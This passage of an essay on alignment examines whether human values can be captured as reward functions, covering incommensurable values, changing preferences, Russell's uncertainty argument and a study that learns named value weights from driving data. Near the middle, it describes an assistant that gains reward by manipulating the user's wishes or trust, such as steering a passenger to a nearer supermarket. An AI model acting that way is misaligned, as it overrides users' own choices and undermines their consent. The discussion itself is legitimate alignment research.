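Absolute priorities violate continuity. Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above everything else. If this ranking is strict, no gain in performance makes up for even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing control. No finite penalty for losing control can enforce that in every situation. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a reward function can express three other families of goals: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could have done as well as what it did.

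Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it inconsistently. That defends the theorem but is little help to an IRL program, which observes only behavior.

### Values without a common scale

Completeness is the most disputed of the five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject the idea that some goals are incomparable. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that many of our most important values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, builds on Berlin to argue that such values have no correct weights to discover.

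Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would make it the better choice, and it probably wouldn't.

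Some decision theorists consider such gaps irrational because they seem to leave a person open to exploitation. A person with a place in the democracy and a small grant might swap both for a place in the secure country, which seems no worse, and then swap that for a place in the democracy without the grant. Each swap looked acceptable, but the person has lost the grant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the person can refuse any option worse than one they have already given up. That rule blocks the second swap without requiring the person to rank the two countries.

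Current methods tend to hide these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that researchers who collect comparisons often force people to choose between options they can't compare. If passengers split evenly between a scenic ride and a fast one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two rides the same reward. It also predicts that making one ride better by a full point would raise its share to 73%. If the passengers had no way of weighing scenery against speed, the share might hardly move. (It might also hardly move if they hadn't noticed the improvement, so this test can't settle the question alone.)

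The usual technical response is to keep a separate score for each value and discard only the options that another option beats on every score. Spizzirri objects that the machine still has to choose among the remaining options, so it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. Spizzirri thinks a machine that chooses arbitrarily can no longer be said to act on human values.

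That seems too strong. The would-be emigrant also has to act, and tossing a coin to decide wouldn't mean abandoning their values. An arbitrary choice is compatible with a person's values when it is among options those values leave open. A car can also offer both rides and ask which one the person wants. Asking becomes impractical when a system has to make many decisions quickly, as in Spizzirri's own example of a system that moderates online content.

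### What a ranking leaves out

Even a complete ranking of a person's preferences doesn't include the reasons for them. Suppose two commuters avoid the lane past the school, one out of concern for the children and the other because of the speed bumps. In August, when the school is empty, only the first would take the lane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values like these, so a program that records only the preferences will often extend them wrongly to new situations.

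A defender of reward functions can answer that the reasons belong in the features. A reward function with separate weights for nearby children and speed bumps can describe both commuters correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this partly works, but they doubt that every value reduces to features a machine can observe. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. A large enough neural network might compute that too. So the example of the two commuters mainly shows that behavior during the school term is poor evidence of people's reasons, not that a reward function couldn't express them.

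Justifications are harder to fit into a reward function. If a parent wants cars kept out of the lane and a nurse needs to drive down it to reach the hospital on time, the parent's reward function has a large penalty for driving there and the nurse's has a small one. A mediator who knew their reasons might suggest moving the school gate around the corner, which averaging the penalties would never produce. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about disputes over free speech, where a ranking makes a reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste.

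They also complain that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behavior, including addiction, impulse and social pressure. Someone may put a career before relationships out of ambition or because other people expect it, and their preferences look the same either way. Economists have tried to filter out choices that people make when they are addicted or badly informed. But deciding which choices to filter out takes a judgment that the preferences don't provide, much like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said are needed to infer values from behavior.

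A preference can also be unacceptable. A driver may enjoy frightening cyclists, and a machine that inferred the driver's preferences perfectly would include that one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have each machine meet the standards of its role, as a good chauffeur does, instead of targeting individual preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. This would rule out frightening cyclists, but people would still have the difficult task of agreeing on the standards.

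Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick models of value". These would be structured descriptions that separate values from cravings, record how values support one another, and include shared norms. If someone asked an assistant with such a model for help with their health, it might find out that they want vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

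In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They chose the papers from those that cite four well-known works, mostly about training on human feedback, so the sample leaned toward preference-based methods. A method can work without a definition of values, but without one it is hard to say what its success means.

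### When values change

A reward function learned today may also be wrong in ten years, because people's preferences change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change. If someone learns more about what they like, a machine can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But when people take up new ways of life or adapt to bad circumstances, their later preferences aren't better informed than their earlier ones, and it isn't obvious which a machine should satisfy.

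Spizzirri adds that AI will change what values mean. Consent, for example, once meant explicit approval. If people come to trust an assistant because its training rewarded it for winning their trust, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the rule "get the user's consent" no longer protects them as intended. New data may not help if they still use the old terms. Spizzirri limits the objection to specifications that have stopped updating, and thinks a fixed one is often adequate for a tool with a bounded task and outside supervision.

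Updating is also risky because a machine that serves changing wishes may gain by changing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward $R(s,c)$ depends on the state $s$ and the current context $c$, such as the user's latest instruction. If the assistant maximizes total reward over time, it benefits from contexts where reward is easy to get. A car that got more reward for short trips than for long ones would have an incentive to persuade its passenger to go to a nearer supermarket.

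One proposal is to make different sequences of contexts incomparable for the machine, so that it tries to do well at whatever the user asks but has no preference about what the user asks for. Incomplete preferences, which make human values hard to write as a reward, would then serve as a safety feature. Its proponents acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this in at scale.

### Russell's wider sense of "preferences"

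Stuart Russell, who defends learning from preferences, uses "preference" to mean everything a person cares about, including promises, fairness and other people's welfare. In this sense, the first commuter's concern for the children and a wish to become a better person are both preferences. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly defines values as "systematic preferences", but warns that the list of relevant preferences grows without limit once people start to reflect.

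This wider sense of "preference" answers the objection that preferences leave out morality, but it doesn't make preferences easier to learn. A concern for fairness that covers a person's whole life requires a reward function with a long memory, and the longer the memory, the more reward functions fit the same behavior.

Russell responds that the machine should stay uncertain about human preferences. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that the machine may keep learning about them but "will never achieve complete certainty".

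The same paper objects that a machine can't be under safe control if it doesn't know how it should do its job. But in the cooperative game described earlier, uncertainty gives the robot a reason to learn from the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also grant that uncertainty about the goal may prevent some dangerous incentives.

Making a machine uncertain about the reward function helps less when values have no common scale. Suppose a car assigns equal probability to passing the school being as bad as half a minute of travel and as bad as five minutes. If it maximizes expected reward, it acts as if the figure were 2.75 minutes. That is sensible if the passenger has a true figure in mind, but otherwise the average doesn't estimate anything, and asking more questions won't improve it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore argues for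 combining Russell's uncertainty with incomplete preferences, so that a machine can treat a trade-off it hasn't yet learned differently from one that no one could tell it.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much these objections matter depends on what the reward function is for. In 2015 Paul Christiano distinguished narrow value learning, which aims to learn enough about what people want to do a particular task, from ambitious value learning, which aims at a full account of what is good for them. The objections affect the two very differently:

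| Objection | Planning someone's routes | Deciding what is good for someone |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals depend on the past | Add a few facts to the state | The relevant past may be a whole life |
| Rankings leave out reasons | Causes errors when roads or rules change | Reasons are needed in situations nobody has faced |
| Some values can't be compared | Seldom matters, and the car can offer both routes | Affects many of the most important decisions |
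| Values change | Collect new data | The machine may be causing the change |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, among the strongest critics of using preferences to represent human values, accept a single reward function for narrow tasks. When people plan a trip or buy groceries, they are usually willing to trade time against comfort or quality against cost. But a reward function that works for these tasks is of little use for predicting how the same person would choose between a career and a family.

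The boundary isn't always clear. Setting the school penalty is part of planning a route, but it also means deciding how much a risk to children counts against other goals, and some parents would refuse to put a number on that. It also matters who is asked, because a system is always aligned for somebody, as LaCroix (2026) stresses in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*.

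### Learning what a value means

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn separate, named values instead of a single unlabelled score. Their program first learns a reward function for each value, which represents what that value means in a given setting. It then learns how much weight a particular person or simulated agent gives to each value.

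In their example, a driver can take a short, congested route through the city center or a slightly slower highway. The center scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the center at $2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ and the highway at $2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$, and so takes the highway. Anyone who saw only the choice might conclude that this driver cared more about the environment than about time. (The weights also depend on the units, so "twice as important" means little until someone has fixed the scales.)

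The program learns the meanings from comparisons in which experts say how much better one trip is than another on a single value. It fits these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. It learns the weights by applying maximum entropy IRL to an agent's behavior.

The route-choice test covered three values on a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 road segments. Sustainability meant low fuel use, efficiency meant short travel time, and comfort meant avoiding fast roads. The program learned all three meanings almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons per value. The test was easy because the program received fuel use, travel time and discomfort as inputs and only had to match each value to one of them.

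The weights were harder. In every case the program reproduced the simulated agents' routes exactly, apart from ties, but it sometimes got their values wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Agent 1, learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Agent 2, true weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Agent 2, learned weights | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

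The program infers that the first agent gives some weight to sustainability, but the agent gives it none. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so more weight on one value can make up for less on the other. Observing more trips wouldn't have helped, because the program already had each agent's complete policy.

The error would matter if a slower route used much less fuel. Between two equally comfortable routes, the first agent always prefers the faster one. A car using the learned weights would choose the slower one whenever that saved more than about three units of fuel for each unit of time lost, on the paper's scales. On random pairs of trips, including poor ones the agent would never take, the learned weights still correctly predicted the agent's preference 95% of the time.

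A second test, with simulated firefighters, went much better. The two values were professionalism and proximity, defined here as saving as many lives as possible even at great risk to the firefighter. The program recovered the weights to within 0.002. One likely reason is that the simulated drivers always took the best route, while the firefighters chose probabilistically, which reveals more about the strength of their preferences.

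This approach meets some of the objections. Named values give at least a rough reason for each choice, and two people can compare the weights they give each value. But the total is still a weighted sum, so the method assumes that enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. It also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true, particularly in multicultural societies. Fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another.

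They also note that a driver may put efficiency first in general but sustainability first in densely populated areas. A single set of weights can't describe this, so they propose learning different weights for different contexts. They have tried a related method on real data about one-off decisions, but not yet on sequences of choices like those real drivers make.
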